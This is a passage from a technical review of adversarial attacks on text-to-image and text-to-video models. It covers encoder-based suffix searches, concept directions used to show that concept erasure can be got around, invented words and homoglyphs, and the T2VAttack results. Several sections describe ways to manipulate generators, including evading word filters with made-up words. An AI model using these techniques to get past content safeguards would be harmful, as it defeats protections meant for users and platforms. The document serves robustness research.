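Shahgir and colleagues tried three explanations. The first was that more natural sentences are easier targets, since swans swim in lakes more often than horses do. They measured naturalness by how predictable each sentence was to a language model, and naturalness had almost no correlation with success (0.05). The turtle example fits this result, because fish are surely more common in aquariums than turtles are.

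Another explanation was that the model leans towards certain objects before it knows which one the prompt names. To find this leaning, they replaced the noun with a blank padding token and compared the embedding of "A ___ swimming in a lake" with those of the two full sentences. The mean success rate was 40% when the target was closer to the blank sentence than the original was, and 12% when it was farther away. (The printed formula, read literally, has the opposite sign, but the paper's description and its turtle example both fit this reading.)

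The remaining explanation was that the generator is bad at drawing some targets. Stable Diffusion often fails at "a dragon guarding a treasure" even with no suffix, and the share of plain target prompts it drew correctly correlated weakly with success (0.28). Combining the last two factors separated the pairs better than either did alone. Attempts succeeded 60% of the time when the generator drew the target reliably and the target was closer to the blank sentence, and about 5% of the time when neither held. These groups have only 27 and 19 pairs, and on the caption pairs the gap shrank to 35% against 9%.

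The bias towards turtles can be measured in the encoder alone, but how well dragons are drawn depends on the generator. A different generator with the same encoder would have the same bias but might draw dragons well. An attack that exploits the encoder's bias should therefore transfer to another generator better than one that relies on what a particular generator draws well. The study did not test this, because its two versions of Stable Diffusion have separately trained encoders, and suffixes found on one did not work on the other.

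Some suffixes work because they name the target. The search often put the target noun into the suffix, and when Shahgir and colleagues blocked "castle", the search used "palace", "chateau" or "castle" split into fragments, which worked just as well. Adding two words, one of them "porsche", turned a red panda in a forest into a car. The study does not test the original sentence with the target noun simply added at the end, so it is hard to say how much of the 26.4% came from the search. Naming the target is evidently not enough for every pair, though, since a knight never replaced the dragon and a red car never became a blue one.

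### Pushing away from the original

The first search of this kind against Stable Diffusion had no target at all. Zhuang and colleagues looked for five extra characters that would move the prompt's embedding as far as possible from where it started:

$$\min_{x'} \; \cos\big(\tau(x), \tau(x')\big)$$

where $\tau$ is CLIP's text encoder, $x$ the original prompt and $x'$ the altered one. They called the attack "query-free" because the search never runs the image generator. Dropping the target term from Shahgir and colleagues' score gives essentially the same objective.

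In two dimensions, the altered prompts (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) both have similarity 0.6 to the original, so this objective rates them equally. With the target at (0, 1), the entity-swap score would be 0.2 for the first and −1.4 for the second. In a space with thousands of dimensions, there are far more ways to move away from the original, and this objective doesn't favor those that mean anything in particular. It therefore suits an attacker who only wants the picture to be wrong.

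Zhuang and colleagues tested the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 20 simple scenes and ten images per scene. They used CLIP score to measure how well each image matched its original sentence. The score averaged 0.277 without an attack and 0.271 with five random characters. The best of three search methods, a genetic algorithm that repeatedly mutates and selects candidates, lowered it to 0.203. Random characters barely changed the score, so the search mattered, although 20 scenes is a small sample.

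A suffix containing a capital E, added to a sentence about a black bicycle against a brick wall, produced pictures of something like the film robot WALL-E. The researchers were puzzled and suspected that the encoder had joined "wall" and "E", so they tried adding "E", "WALLE" and "-E" directly. These gave scores between 0.285 and 0.297, close to the 0.293 of the unaltered prompt, while the suffix from the search gave 0.217. Joining "wall" and "E" therefore did not explain the suffix's effect.

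Shahgir and colleagues later imitated the attack by restricting their search to single keyboard characters. Such suffixes could remove something from a picture, like the young man from "a snake and a young man", but could not turn a flower into a leaf. Shahgir and colleagues suspect that stray characters disturb the embedding without adding information to it. Li and colleagues adapted Zhuang and colleagues' attack to video, but it did not lower the match between video and prompt by more than 3.3 points on any of their four models, from starting scores of about 80. *CAHS-Attack* (2025) still minimizes the same cosine similarity to attack Stable Diffusion, an image model.

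### A direction for a concept

Zhuang and colleagues also tried to remove one chosen thing from a picture and leave the rest. They had ChatGPT write sentences such as "A bird flew high in the sky and a young man" and "The sun set over the horizon and a young man", and made a copy of each without the young man. They subtracted the embedding of each shorter sentence from that of the longer one to estimate roughly what "and a young man" contributes. They kept only the dimensions in which this difference nearly always had the same sign, and the search pushed the embedding away from the original along those dimensions alone. The CLIP score between the images and the thing to be removed fell from 0.229 to 0.186, a smaller drop than in the untargeted attack, as expected for a harder task.

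Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, kept the sizes of the differences as well as their signs, and averaged them:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f(P_i^{\text{with}}) - f(P_i^{\text{without}})\Big)$$

Here $f$ is a text encoder, and each of the $N$ pairs consists of two similar prompts, one with the concept and one without. The result, $\hat{c}$, is the concept direction. If the bird pair gives a difference of (0.3, 0.5) and the sunset pair gives (−0.3, 0.3), the average is (0, 0.4). The first coordinate, which depended on the scene, cancels, and the second, which both pairs share, remains.

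Adding this direction to the embedding of another prompt gives the search a target point, even if nobody has written a sentence with that embedding. The entity-swap score, by contrast, requires the attacker to supply a target sentence. The averaging works only if a concept shifts the embedding in roughly the same way in every context, which may not hold equally for CLIP, T5 and a language model. Hsu and colleagues used such directions to show that several image models could still depict a concept after changes intended to stop them from depicting it, known as concept erasure.

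### What the attacker has to know

All these searches need the text encoder but not the generator's weights. Searches that use gradients need the encoder's weights, because the backward pass runs through them. A genetic algorithm needs only the encoder's output for each candidate, but this difference rarely matters in practice because anyone who can run a published encoder also has its weights. Hsu and colleagues' directions do not require knowing which model will receive the prompt, but the search still relies on an encoder similar to that model's.

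*CAHS-Attack* justifies this setting by noting that the CLIP encoder entirely determines the text input in Stable Diffusion. This is nearly true of video models that use T5's final output directly, such as LTX-Video. For HunyuanVideo, an attacker would also need the system instruction and the token refiner's weights. If a service's developer has not disclosed the encoder, the attacker has to guess it, and the search then optimizes a score that may be only weakly related to the vectors the video model receives.

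## Why do encoders find meaning in nonsense words and unusual spellings?

The searches described above can use any token, so the prompts they produce often contain nonsense tokens, strings that no dictionary lists. An encoder still gives each of these strings an embedding, and the generator often draws something recognizable from it. People first noticed this in 2022 by typing odd words into image models, and most of the direct evidence still comes from image models with CLIP encoders. For video, the closest evidence comes from real but rare words.

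### How a tokenizer cuts an invented word

According to *Tokenizers*, a university course chapter, a tokenizer must turn any string into tokens and should split rare words into reusable pieces, such as "un", "fore" and "seen" for "unforeseen".

CLIP uses byte-pair encoding, a method that Philip Gage published in 1994 for compressing data. To build the vocabulary, a program starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges the pair into a new entry, and repeats this thousands of times. To cut a new word, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order and never undoes one. T5's tokenizer instead gives each piece a probability $p$, compares whole cuts of the word, and picks the one with the highest product:

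$$P(\text{cut}) = \prod_{j} p(\text{piece}_j)$$

Byte-pair encoding and a T5-type tokenizer can split the same invented word differently. Suppose a toy vocabulary contains "panda" and "roo", and its merges come in the order a+n, a+r, o+o, p+an, pan+d, pand+a, r+oo. These merges assemble "panda" correctly on its own. In the invented animal name "pandaroo", however, byte-pair encoding applies a+r early, which joins the last letter of "panda" to the first letter of "roo" and produces pand|ar|oo. A T5-type tokenizer instead chooses the most probable split. If the probabilities are 1 in 50,000 for "panda", 1 in 100,000 for "roo", 1 in a million for "pand", 1 in 500 for "ar" and 1 in 2,000 for "oo", it chooses panda|roo, which is 200 times more probable than pand|ar|oo.

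| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Method | Marks | Cut with the toy vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 49,408 | byte-pair | end of a word | pand, ar, oo |
| T5 | 32,000 | most probable cut | start of a word | panda, roo |
| Llama 3 | 128,000 | byte-pair | start of a word | pand, ar, oo |

The real vocabularies may split "pandaroo" differently, because they were built from different text. Llama 3's is four times the size of T5's, which leaves room for longer pieces.

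Whether an encoder can reuse a familiar word's token inside a made-up word also depends on how its tokenizer marks word boundaries. CLIP marks the end of a word, so "panda" as a complete word and "panda" at the start of a longer word are different vocabulary entries with different vectors. T5 and Llama mark the start of a word instead. Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* gives the example of "Hello world", where the token for "world" includes the space before it. So T5 or Llama could reuse the ordinary token for "panda" in "pandaroo", if the vocabulary has one, but CLIP could not. In "babypanda", CLIP could reuse its token for the complete word, but T5 and Llama could not.

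CLIP and T5 also handle unfamiliar letters differently. CLIP's tokenizer works on the bytes that encode a character, so a Greek or Korean letter always has its own tokens. T5 has a single "unknown" entry for characters outside its vocabulary, so several foreign letters may end up with the same vector.

### The hidden-vocabulary dispute

DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image model from 2022 that used CLIP text embeddings, was bad at drawing words. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) asked it for "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles", copied the garbled letters from the picture, and used them as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. A longer phrase produced bugs in about half of the images, and a sentence combining it with the bird phrase sometimes produced images of birds eating bugs. They concluded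 that the model seemed to have a hidden vocabulary.

Daras and Dimakis had only query access to the model, so they could not look at any embeddings. They give no success rate over a fixed list of strings, and they say that finding reliable ones took a lot of experimentation. Their style tests also weakened the claim that one phrase means "birds", since it sometimes produced flying insects.

Critics replied within days. According to The Independent, the research analyst Benjamin Hilton added "3d render" to the bug phrase and got sea-related things. IFLScience's *Text to image AI has created its own secret language researcher claims* reports that when he repeated a test in which two whales talk about food, the text read "Evve waeles", which he took to be nonsense or a corruption of "whales". He thought most of the effect was random noise but conceded that the bird phrase worked every time.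 The AI researcher Joscha Bach (2022) agreed that the bird phrase was real but argued that its connection to the text in the pictures was spurious, because the model garbles its spelling differently each time and the "secret words" are random strings.

The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?* pointed out that DALL-E 2 must produce an image for every prompt, even one it cannot interpret. That explains why nonsense produces images, but not why one string keeps producing pictures of birds.

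The most specific explanation concerns the tokenizer. In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, Millière (2022) noted that CLIP's tokenizer splits the Latin names of two bird families, Apodidae (swifts) and Ploceidae (weavers), and that the bird phrase may share their initial tokens. He offered this as a possible partial cause and did not test it. Daras and Dimakis had conjectured that the phrase's embedding lies close to that of "bird". Both could be right, since shared tokens could bring the embeddings close together.

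### Words built from pieces of other words

Millière made nonsense words by joining parts of words for the same thing in several languages. For example, he combined the Italian "uccelli", French "oiseaux", German "Vögel" and Spanish "pájaros" into "uccoisegeljaros", and DALL-E 2 drew birds. Cutting the words at arbitrary places worked just as well, so the pieces don't need to match CLIP's tokens, although the tokenizer may still find recognizable fragments in the result.

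He then tried some of the strings on DALL-E mini, which is not a diffusion model and has a different tokenizer, taken from the language model BART. Only some of these had the same effect.

| Invented word | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E mini |
|---|---|---|
| maripofarterling | butterflies | butterflies |
| farpapmaripterling | butterflies | mushrooms |
| voiscellpajaraux | birds | houses |
| eidelucertlagarzard | lizards | houses |
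| Beaussoncour | historic French town | French portraits in a 17th-century style |

The first two words combine pieces of the same names for a butterfly in different orders, and only one transferred between the two models. Tokenization could explain this, because reordering the pieces can change how the tokenizer splits the word, but the models also differ in training data, size and design.

"Beaussoncour" comes from another experiment, which used invented words that resemble a certain kind of word but contain no meaningful part of a real one. "Woldenbüchel" produced views of a German or Austrian village, and invented Latin species names produced organisms. Millière suggests that the houses in the table may have a similar cause, with DALL-E mini responding to the French look of the string rather than to the word pieces in it. He also guesses that larger models are more susceptible because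 they learn stronger associations between word pieces and pictures. Two models are too few to establish that, and the paper shows sample images rather than success rates. Millière warns that invented words can get past filters that look for listed words, as do Daras and Dimakis.

### Letters that look the same

A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but has a different code, such as the Latin A and the Greek Α, so a tokenizer receives a different character even though the reader sees the same text. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) changed single letters in harmless prompts for DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. When they replaced the first letter of "A city in bright sunshine" with the Greek Α, DALL-E 2 drew cities with traditional Greek architecture, two of which looked like Athens.

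To measure the effect on Stable Diffusion, they wrote 30 prompts about people, buildings and other subjects and generated ten images for each, with and without the foreign letter. A separate CLIP model then compared the images with a prompt that named the culture, such as "A small Greek town". They measured bias as the relative increase in similarity, so a rise from 0.20 to 0.25 would be a bias of 25%. All five letters they tested shifted the images towards the expected culture, though the Cyrillic letter had a weaker effect than the others. The effect was weaker in longer prompts, and strong explicit descriptions could suppress it.

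Two further experiments point to the encoder as the cause. In one, Struppek and colleagues subtracted the embedding of a Latin character from that of a Korean or Arabic one and added the difference to the embedding of an ordinary English prompt. The pictures shifted as they would have if the prompt had contained the non-Latin letter. In the other, they retrained only the encoder, so that prompts with non-Latin letters got nearly the same embeddings as their Latin versions. This removed almost all of the bias.

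Struppek and colleagues also compared CLIP with M-CLIP, a version trained on about a hundred languages. They measured, in standard deviations, how much closer the embeddings of words for a culture are to characters from that culture's script than to Latin characters. For CLIP, the effect ranged from 1.07 for African characters to 1.86 for Cyrillic, and all results were statistically significant. For M-CLIP, it ranged from −0.46 to 0.40, and none of the five results was significant. They infer that multilingual training gives more stable embeddings for foreign letters. They generated no images with M-CLIP, so the comparison covers only embeddings. By the same reasoning, Wan, whose umT5 encoder is multilingual, should be less prone to the effect than a video model that relies on CLIP, but this is untested.

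### Would a different encoder weaken the effect?

If the fragment explanation is right, changing the tokenizer should make particular strings fail, but not necessarily nonsense words in general. T5 was trained on web text, where "Apodidae" presumably occurs near words about birds, so someone could look for new strings built from T5's fragments.

Another explanation is that rare tokens pick up stray associations from the few places where they occur in the training data. A Greek letter in a mostly English collection of captions will often accompany a picture of Greece, so the letter alone comes to stand for the place. This predicts a weaker effect in encoders trained on more varied data, as in the M-CLIP result, but no particular advantage for T5 or language models as such. *How Tokenizer Choices Shape Hidden Risks in Popular Language Models* found barely trained tokens in language models too,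 such as "ephritidae", from Tephritidae, a family of fruit flies. The embedding of such a token could be erratic without being associated with any particular picture.

The explanation that most clearly predicts a difference between encoders is CLIP's training task. CLIP only needs a rough match between caption and image, and a string of bird-like fragments may provide one. Language models have to predict exact words in order, so a jumble of fragments should have a less fixed meaning for them. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) reports one sign of loose reading: DALL-E 2 sometimes depicts both senses of an ambiguous noun in one image, or lets one word modify two different objects. The paper studied a single complete system, so the cause could be the generator instead of the encoder. Koishigarina and colleagues found that CLIP's text embeddings record which attribute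 belongs to which object, which gives some reason to doubt that the encoder is the cause.

Daras and Dimakis asked in 2022 whether Imagen, Google's image model with a language-model encoder, also had a hidden vocabulary. Neither they nor Millière nor Struppek and colleagues tested invented words or look-alike letters on a generator with T5 or a language model as its encoder. One could run a first test without a generator by embedding the same list of invented words with CLIP, T5 and Qwen2.5-VL and checking how often each encoder places them near the intended animal, with random strings of the same length as a control.

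### Rare words on video models

Dialect words can partly substitute for that test. "Sotong" means squid in Singaporean English, but it is so rare in most training text that an encoder may have to rely almost entirely on the word's fragments. In *DialectGen*, Zhou, An and colleagues (2025) measured how such words affect 17 image and video models.

The researchers collected 1,126 words from dictionaries of African American, British, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English, filtered them, and paired each remaining word with a Standard American equivalent. A language model wrote short and detailed prompts using the standard word, and the researchers then swapped in the dialect word to create pairs such as "a squid on a counter" and "a sotong on a counter". Two speakers of the dialect had to confirm that the prompts in each pair meant the same thing and that the dialect version was unambiguous.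 This check removed 35.9% of the prompts and left 4,200.

An automatic scorer, VQAScore, then compared both outputs with the standard prompt. The drop for a pair is the standard output's score minus the dialect output's score, divided by the standard output's score. Across models, these drops correlated at 0.968 with those from human ratings of a 5% sample. The table shows the video results and the number of denoising steps the researchers used. VideoCrafter-2 is from Tencent and Cosmos-1 is from Nvidia.

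| Video model | Encoder | Steps | Drop, short prompts | Drop, detailed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-1 | T5-XXL | 35 | 20.5% | 14.3% |
| Open-Sora | T5 | 30 | 26.6% | 14.1% |
| VideoCrafter-2 | CLIP | 50 | 30.2% | 18.3% |
| CogVideoX | T5-XXL | 10 | 42.6% | 29.6% |
| Wan 2.1 | umT5 | 12 | 47.3% | 31.9% |

A single unfamiliar word cut Wan's score on short prompts by nearly half. The type of encoder does not predict the drop, since the models with T5-type encoders include both the best and the worst, and the CLIP model is in the middle, but the number of sampling steps might. To save computation, Zhou and colleagues ran Wan with 12 steps and CogVideoX with 10, far below the roughly 50 typical for Wan, and these two models did worst. They also scored lower than Open-Sora and VideoCrafter-2 on standard short prompts. The table is therefore only weak evidence that umT5 handles rare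 words worse than other encoders do.

The image models do not show a benefit from T5 either. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which uses only CLIP, lost 27.1% on short prompts, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which adds T5-XXL to two CLIP encoders, lost 29.4%. Averaged over the five dialects, the newer model's published scores were about 7 points higher than the older model's on standard wording, but only about 3 points higher on dialect wording. None of the video models in the study is known to use a language model like Qwen or Gemma, so the newest type of encoder remains untested here.

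Zhou and colleagues blame the training data, which fits the stray-association account. For each unambiguous dialect word, they counted how often it and its standard equivalent occur, then calculated the dialect word's share of the total, so 0.50 is an even split. In mC4, the web text used to train umT5, the share was 0.29 for British English and 0.02 for Indian English. In LAION-2B, a collection of image captions, it was 0.37 and 0.03. Most models lost far less performance on British words than on Indian ones. Wan also followed this pattern, losing 31% on British words and 53% on Indian ones, but it lost more on British words than any other model.

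Zhou and colleagues also tested whether models respond to keywords and ignore grammar. On 300 prompts and three image models, African American English grammar lowered scores by at most 1.5%, while dialect words lowered them by 23% to 31%. They attribute this to CLIP-style encoders that treat a prompt as an unordered collection of words. But two of the three models also contain T5, and the changes in grammar kept the meaning, so "a fish big and fresh" should give the same picture as "a big and fresh fish" even with an encoder that analyses grammar perfectly.

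Wan's poor results could mean that the generator cannot draw a squid or that the encoder does not connect "sotong" with one. Attempts to fix the model help distinguish these explanations. Rewording prompts with a language model before they reached Wan raised the average dialect score from 51.58 to at most 58.00. The paper reports this as a 6.4% gain, but it is 6.4 points on the VQAScore scale, or about 12% of the starting score. Rewording failed partly because the language model misinterpreted the same words. It changed the Indian English "matha", a monastery, to "math", and turned a Singaporean student "feeling blur", meaning confused, into a blurry student. Further training of Wan's generator raised the dialect score by 3.2 points but cut the score on ordinary captions from 77.73 to 54.18.

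Zhou and colleagues' own method raised the dialect average to 75.02, a gain of 23.44 points. It retrains only umT5 and leaves the generator alone. The main part of the training minimizes the embedding displacement between each dialect prompt and its standard twin:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(1 - \cos\big(\pi(p_i^{d}),\, \pi_0(p_i^{s})\big)\Big)$$

Here $p_i^{d}$ is the dialect prompt, $p_i^{s}$ is the standard prompt, $\pi$ is the encoder in training and $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the original. Two other terms keep ordinary captions and the standard senses of ambiguous words close to their original embeddings. The score on ordinary captions fell by less than one point.

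Wan could therefore already draw most of these things, and the weak point was the step from spelling to embedding. Zhou and colleagues describe no change to the tokenizer, so "sotong" presumably still breaks into the same fragments, and retraining changed only how the encoder interprets them. The size of the gain is less certain. Zhou and colleagues report evaluating repairs on a held-out tenth of the prompts, but Wan's starting scores are identical to its scores on the full set of detailed prompts, so the averages before and after retraining may cover different prompts. They also describe splitting the data by prompt, and do not say that they kept the words separate. If "sotong" occurred in both the training and the test prompts, the gain shows that an encoder can learn particular rare words, but is little evidence of how it would handle a string it has never seen.

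## How do token-level attacks fare against video models with different encoders?

In *T2VAttack*, Li and colleagues searched for words that damage the output of four video models, which cover three types of text encoder. ModelScope uses CLIP, CogVideoX and Open-Sora use T5, and HunyuanVideo uses a Llama-based language model alongside CLIP. All the prompts are harmless, and an attack counts as effective when the video stops matching the prompt or stops moving, so the results measure only fragility.

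### How the study works

The researchers started from VBench, a standard set of test prompts for video models, and had the language model GPT-4o write 200 more. They kept only the prompts that scored well on all four models, which left 105 about the content of a scene, such as "a corgi is playing drum kit", and 52 about motion, such as "a train speeding down the tracks". This selection makes damage easy to see, because the original videos already match their prompts. It may also exaggerate the damage slightly. Some prompts probably scored well by chance, and their scores would tend to fall after any change.

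To score content, Li and colleagues used ViCLIP, a separate model that gives videos and sentences comparable embeddings. The score is the cosine similarity between the video and the original prompt, divided by 0.364 and shown here on a scale of 0 to 100. ModelScope's starting score of 81.1 corresponds to a raw similarity of about 0.30, and a score of 56.0 to about 0.20. They do not report the score of an unrelated video, so a 30% drop does not mean that 30% of the content disappeared. The motion score adds up how far the pixels move from each frame to the next, so a frozen video scores close to zero.

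They tried three edits:

- **Synonym swap.** A program deletes each word in turn and generates a video without it, to find the words that matter most. It then replaces up to three of them with entries from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.
- **Inserted word.** A program puts one random English word in front of the prompt, generates a video, and repeats this with 64 different words. It keeps the word that did the most damage.
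- **Misspelled inserted word.** A program scrambles the letters of that winning word and leaves the original prompt alone.

All three searches evaluate each candidate using the finished video, so they have to generate a new clip every time. The encoder-only searches on image models skip the generation step.

### Losses by model

The table gives the average drop in the content score, in points and as a share of the starting score. The shares are calculated from the published scores.

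| Video model | Encoder | Starting score | Synonym swap | Inserted word | Misspelled inserted word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | CLIP | 81.1 | 24.4 (30%) | 25.1 (31%) | 19.8 (24%) |
| CogVideoX | T5 | 79.8 | 27.1 (34%) | 24.7 (31%) | 17.5 (22%) |
| Open-Sora | T5 | 80.1 | 25.6 (32%) | 30.1 (38%) | 19.7 (25%) |
| HunyuanVideo | Llama-based and CLIP | 83.0 | 24.2 (29%) | 21.4 (26%) | 15.9 (19%) |

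HunyuanVideo lost the fewest points in every column, but with synonym swaps the difference was negligible: it lost only 0.2 points less than ModelScope, a much older model with about an eighth as many parameters. HunyuanVideo had a larger advantage with inserted words, where it lost 3.3 points less than CogVideoX, the next best.

Models with the same type of encoder were not equally fragile. CogVideoX and Open-Sora both use T5, but inserting a word lowered Open-Sora's average score by 5.4 points more than CogVideoX's. That gap is larger than the 3.7 points between HunyuanVideo and ModelScope, which have very different encoders. The study gives no margins of error for these averages, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

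The losses in the synonym column are similar across models partly because the program stops swapping words once the content score falls to 50, and the four models ended up between 52.7 and 58.8. When Li and colleagues lowered the stopping point to 30 on ModelScope, the loss rose from 24.4 to 29.4 points, and with a stopping point of 70 it was only 17.4. A robust model and a fragile one can therefore show similar losses, because the search stops after a preset amount of damage. The number of swaps needed to reach 50 would distinguish them better. The inserted-word search has no such stopping point, so its column is the fairer comparison.

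The inserted-word figures have a different problem because they describe the worst of 64 attempts. On ModelScope, the loss was 11.9 points with 8 candidate words, 16.7 with 16, 20.3 with 32 and 25.1 with 64. Each doubling adds roughly 4.4 points, and extrapolating this trend back to a single word gives a loss of about zero, so a typical random word probably does little harm.

Some of the 25 points may be due to the starting noise rather than the inserted word. A video model starts from random noise, so 64 clips of the unaltered prompt would also include some poor ones. Li and colleagues do not say whether every clip started from the same noise, and they do not report the worst of 64 clips made with the unaltered prompt. If the noise varied, that comparison would show how much of the 25 points is due to the inserted word.

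### Some of the damage is correct reading

The replacement words are often not synonyms of the originals. In one HunyuanVideo example, the program replaced "panda" with "ailurus", the scientific name for the genus of the red panda, which is a different animal. A model that generated a red panda would be following the altered prompt but would still lose points, because the score compares the video with the original prompt. In another example, "a kangaroo boxing with another kangaroo" became "a kangaroo package with another kangaroo" because the program picked the wrong sense of "box".

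A better encoder could lose more points on prompts where the swap changes the meaning, since it would represent the new words more accurately. Changing "drinking" to "drink" in the panda sentence is a cleaner test because the meaning barely changes, but the averages mix both kinds of swap.

The inserted words seem to work mainly through their ordinary meanings. Two of the altered prompts were "pomelo a cat eating food out of a bowl" and "marmot close up of grapes on a rotating table", and a video model could reasonably respond by showing a fruit or a marmot. Nouns were more common among the winning words than in the full word list, and for motion, verbs were too. ModelScope lost 23.1 points with words from CLIP's own vocabulary and 24.5 with words from the vocabulary of BERT, a language model that ModelScope does not use. If the attack relied on quirks in how CLIP handles particular tokens,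 words from CLIP's vocabulary should have caused the larger drop.

Results by word position support the same conclusion. On ModelScope, adding a word at the front lowered the score by 25.1 points, and adding one at the end lowered it by 20.0. In CLIP, a word at the end cannot change the vectors for the cat or the bowl. The generator therefore received the original description intact, plus something extra, and this addition alone caused a drop four fifths as large.

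Misspelling the inserted word weakened the attack on every model. It removed 21% of the loss on ModelScope, 26% on HunyuanVideo, 29% on CogVideoX and 35% on Open-Sora. This fits the idea that the attack works mostly through the word's meaning, which a misspelling obscures. Four models without error bars are only weak evidence that T5 handles typos better than the other encoders. The test also leaves the original description correctly spelled, so it does not show how any of these encoders would handle a misspelling there, such as "pnada" for "panda".

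### HunyuanVideo keeps moving

The motion results separate the models much more clearly.

| Video model | Starting motion score | Synonym swap | Inserted word | Misspelled inserted word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 45.2 | 35.9 (79%) | 41.8 (92%) | 28.3 (63%) |
| CogVideoX | 83.6 | 54.3 (65%) | 62.9 (75%) | 50.3 (60%) |
| Open-Sora | 67.9 | 48.5 (71%) | 62.4 (92%) | 48.7 (72%) |
| HunyuanVideo | 72.1 | 35.5 (49%) | 29.9 (41%) | 22.1 (31%) |

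Inserting one word nearly stopped the motion in clips from ModelScope and Open-Sora, while HunyuanVideo kept more than half of its motion. HunyuanVideo lost less motion even though the synonym swaps changed its prompts more. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, the altered prompts averaged 0.69 for HunyuanVideo and between 0.77 and 0.87 for the other models.

I would still be careful about comparing motion scores across models, because frame count affects the score a lot. The clips all last two seconds, but ModelScope and CogVideoX produced 16 frames and the other two models produced 49. On unaltered prompts, cutting HunyuanVideo from 49 frames to 17 lowered its motion score from 72.2 to 35.1.

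A low motion score also doesn't always mean the subject is frozen. On CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo, some altered prompts lowered the score by making the moving object smaller or the background calmer. The attack often changed the content too. In an experiment on ModelScope, Li and colleagues made the search favor attacked videos that resembled a still version of the original. Similarity to the original video rose from 67.0 to 86.2 out of 100, while the loss of motion shrank only from 41.8 to 38.4 points. A word can therefore stop most of the movement while leaving much of the scene in place.

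### Searching the encoder alone

None of this shows whether the damage starts in the encoder. To test that, Li and colleagues adapted Zhuang and colleagues' query-free attack, which adds five characters to shift a prompt's embedding without using the generated output. They attacked CLIP in ModelScope, T5 in CogVideoX and Open-Sora, and Llama in HunyuanVideo, trying three search methods on each.

The attack barely worked. The best of the three methods lowered the content score by 3.3 points on ModelScope, 2.8 on CogVideoX, 2.4 on Open-Sora and 0.8 on HunyuanVideo. The largest drops in the motion score were 5.4 points on ModelScope and 6.7 on CogVideoX, while clips from Open-Sora and HunyuanVideo moved slightly more than before.

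The search did move the embeddings, however. On ModelScope, the three methods reached average displacements (one minus the cosine similarity to the original embedding) of 0.23, 0.26 and 0.14. The inserted words moved the embeddings about as far, 0.21 on average, but lowered the score by 25.1 points, compared with about 3 for the three methods.

Within each method, how far a prompt's embedding moved had almost no relation to how much its video degraded. The three rank correlations were 0.08, 0.01 and 0.01, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly and about 0 means they are unrelated.

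An attack's effect on the encoder, at least when measured by distance, therefore does not alone determine whether the attack succeeds against the video model. The generator receives the wording only through the embedding, so the inserted word must still have damaged the video by changing the embedding. The difference is the direction in which the embedding moved.

For a small change $\delta$ in the embedding, the change in the generator's prediction is roughly

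$$\Delta v \approx J\,\delta$$

where $J$ is a matrix that records how strongly this particular generator reacts to a change in each direction. Suppose embeddings have two numbers and an edit shifts them by (0.1, 0.5). A generator that multiplies the first number by 3 and the second by 0.1 changes its prediction by (0.3, 0.05), which has a length of about 0.3. Another generator that multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 3 changes its prediction by (0.01, 1.5), five times as much. Two video models with a shared encoder get the same $\delta$ from the same edit, but each has its own $J$.

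### How much weight the encoder-only test can bear

The comparison between 25.1 points and 3.3 favors the inserted word, which was chosen from 64 candidates because it damaged the video most. The five-character string was chosen without that feedback. A fairer test would be whether displacement in the encoder predicts which of the 64 words does the most damage, and the inserted-word search already generated the clips needed to check this. If displacement ranked those words badly too, the case against it would be much stronger.

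The attack was also untargeted, so most of the directions it could take were probably irrelevant to the generator. Shahgir and colleagues, working on images, had much more success with a search that targeted a specific object. Li and colleagues did not run that kind of search, so their video result is not evidence against it.

Zhuang and colleagues' five-character attack lowered the match between image and prompt by about 27% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 4% for five characters on ModelScope, a video model that builds on Stable Diffusion. Five characters may still be a weak attack in general, but the Stable Diffusion result is evidence against that. The two studies used different scores, prompts and CLIP encoders, so I can't tell how much of the gap comes from the move to video.

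The near-zero correlations come only from ModelScope and have limited statistical power. If each one covers all 105 content prompts, sampling error alone could hide a true correlation of about 0.2. The average drop was also only 3 points, so chance differences between clips can easily hide any effect of displacement. The correlation might be different over a wider range of losses, or on the T5 models, where it has not been measured.

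HunyuanVideo's 0.8-point result is the weakest evidence about an encoder. The search targeted Llama and apparently not the CLIP vector that HunyuanVideo also uses. A trained refiner then processes Llama's output before it reaches the generator. A search that ignores both the CLIP vector and the refiner optimizes something only loosely connected to the generator's input.

Li and colleagues also ran the models at reduced settings. They generated HunyuanVideo clips at 512 by 320 pixels with 49 frames, while *HunyuanVideo* reports training at up to 1280 by 720 with 129 frames. They found that settings barely affected the content score of unaltered prompts, which stayed between 81.4 and 83.0 across three resolutions and between 81.7 and 83.0 for 13 to 50 denoising steps. They did not repeat the attacks at higher settings.

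The comparison covers only four models, and they differ in size, age, training data and design as well as in their encoders. HunyuanVideo is the only one with a language-model encoder, but it is also the only one with 13 billion parameters and two separate routes for the text. Any of these could explain why it resists the attacks better, and a more careful search would not show which one does.

### Prompt rewriting on HunyuanVideo

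According to Li and colleagues, HunyuanVideo resists inserted words because the prompt is rewritten before it reaches the encoder, not because of the encoder itself.

Tencent's rewriter is a separate model called Hunyuan-Large. According to *HunyuanVideo*, it accepts prompts in many languages, puts them into a standard structure like that of the training captions, and simplifies complicated wording while keeping the user's intent. It then compares its version with the original and corrects it. Given "diffuser a cyclist racing through a bustling city", a rewriter could drop the stray word as a mistake and write a longer description of a cyclist. It could also fix a misspelling. It would be less useful against a synonym swap, because "ailurus" looks like something the user meant. The results fit this fairly well, since HunyuanVideo did better than the others on inserted words and about the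 same as ModelScope on synonyms.
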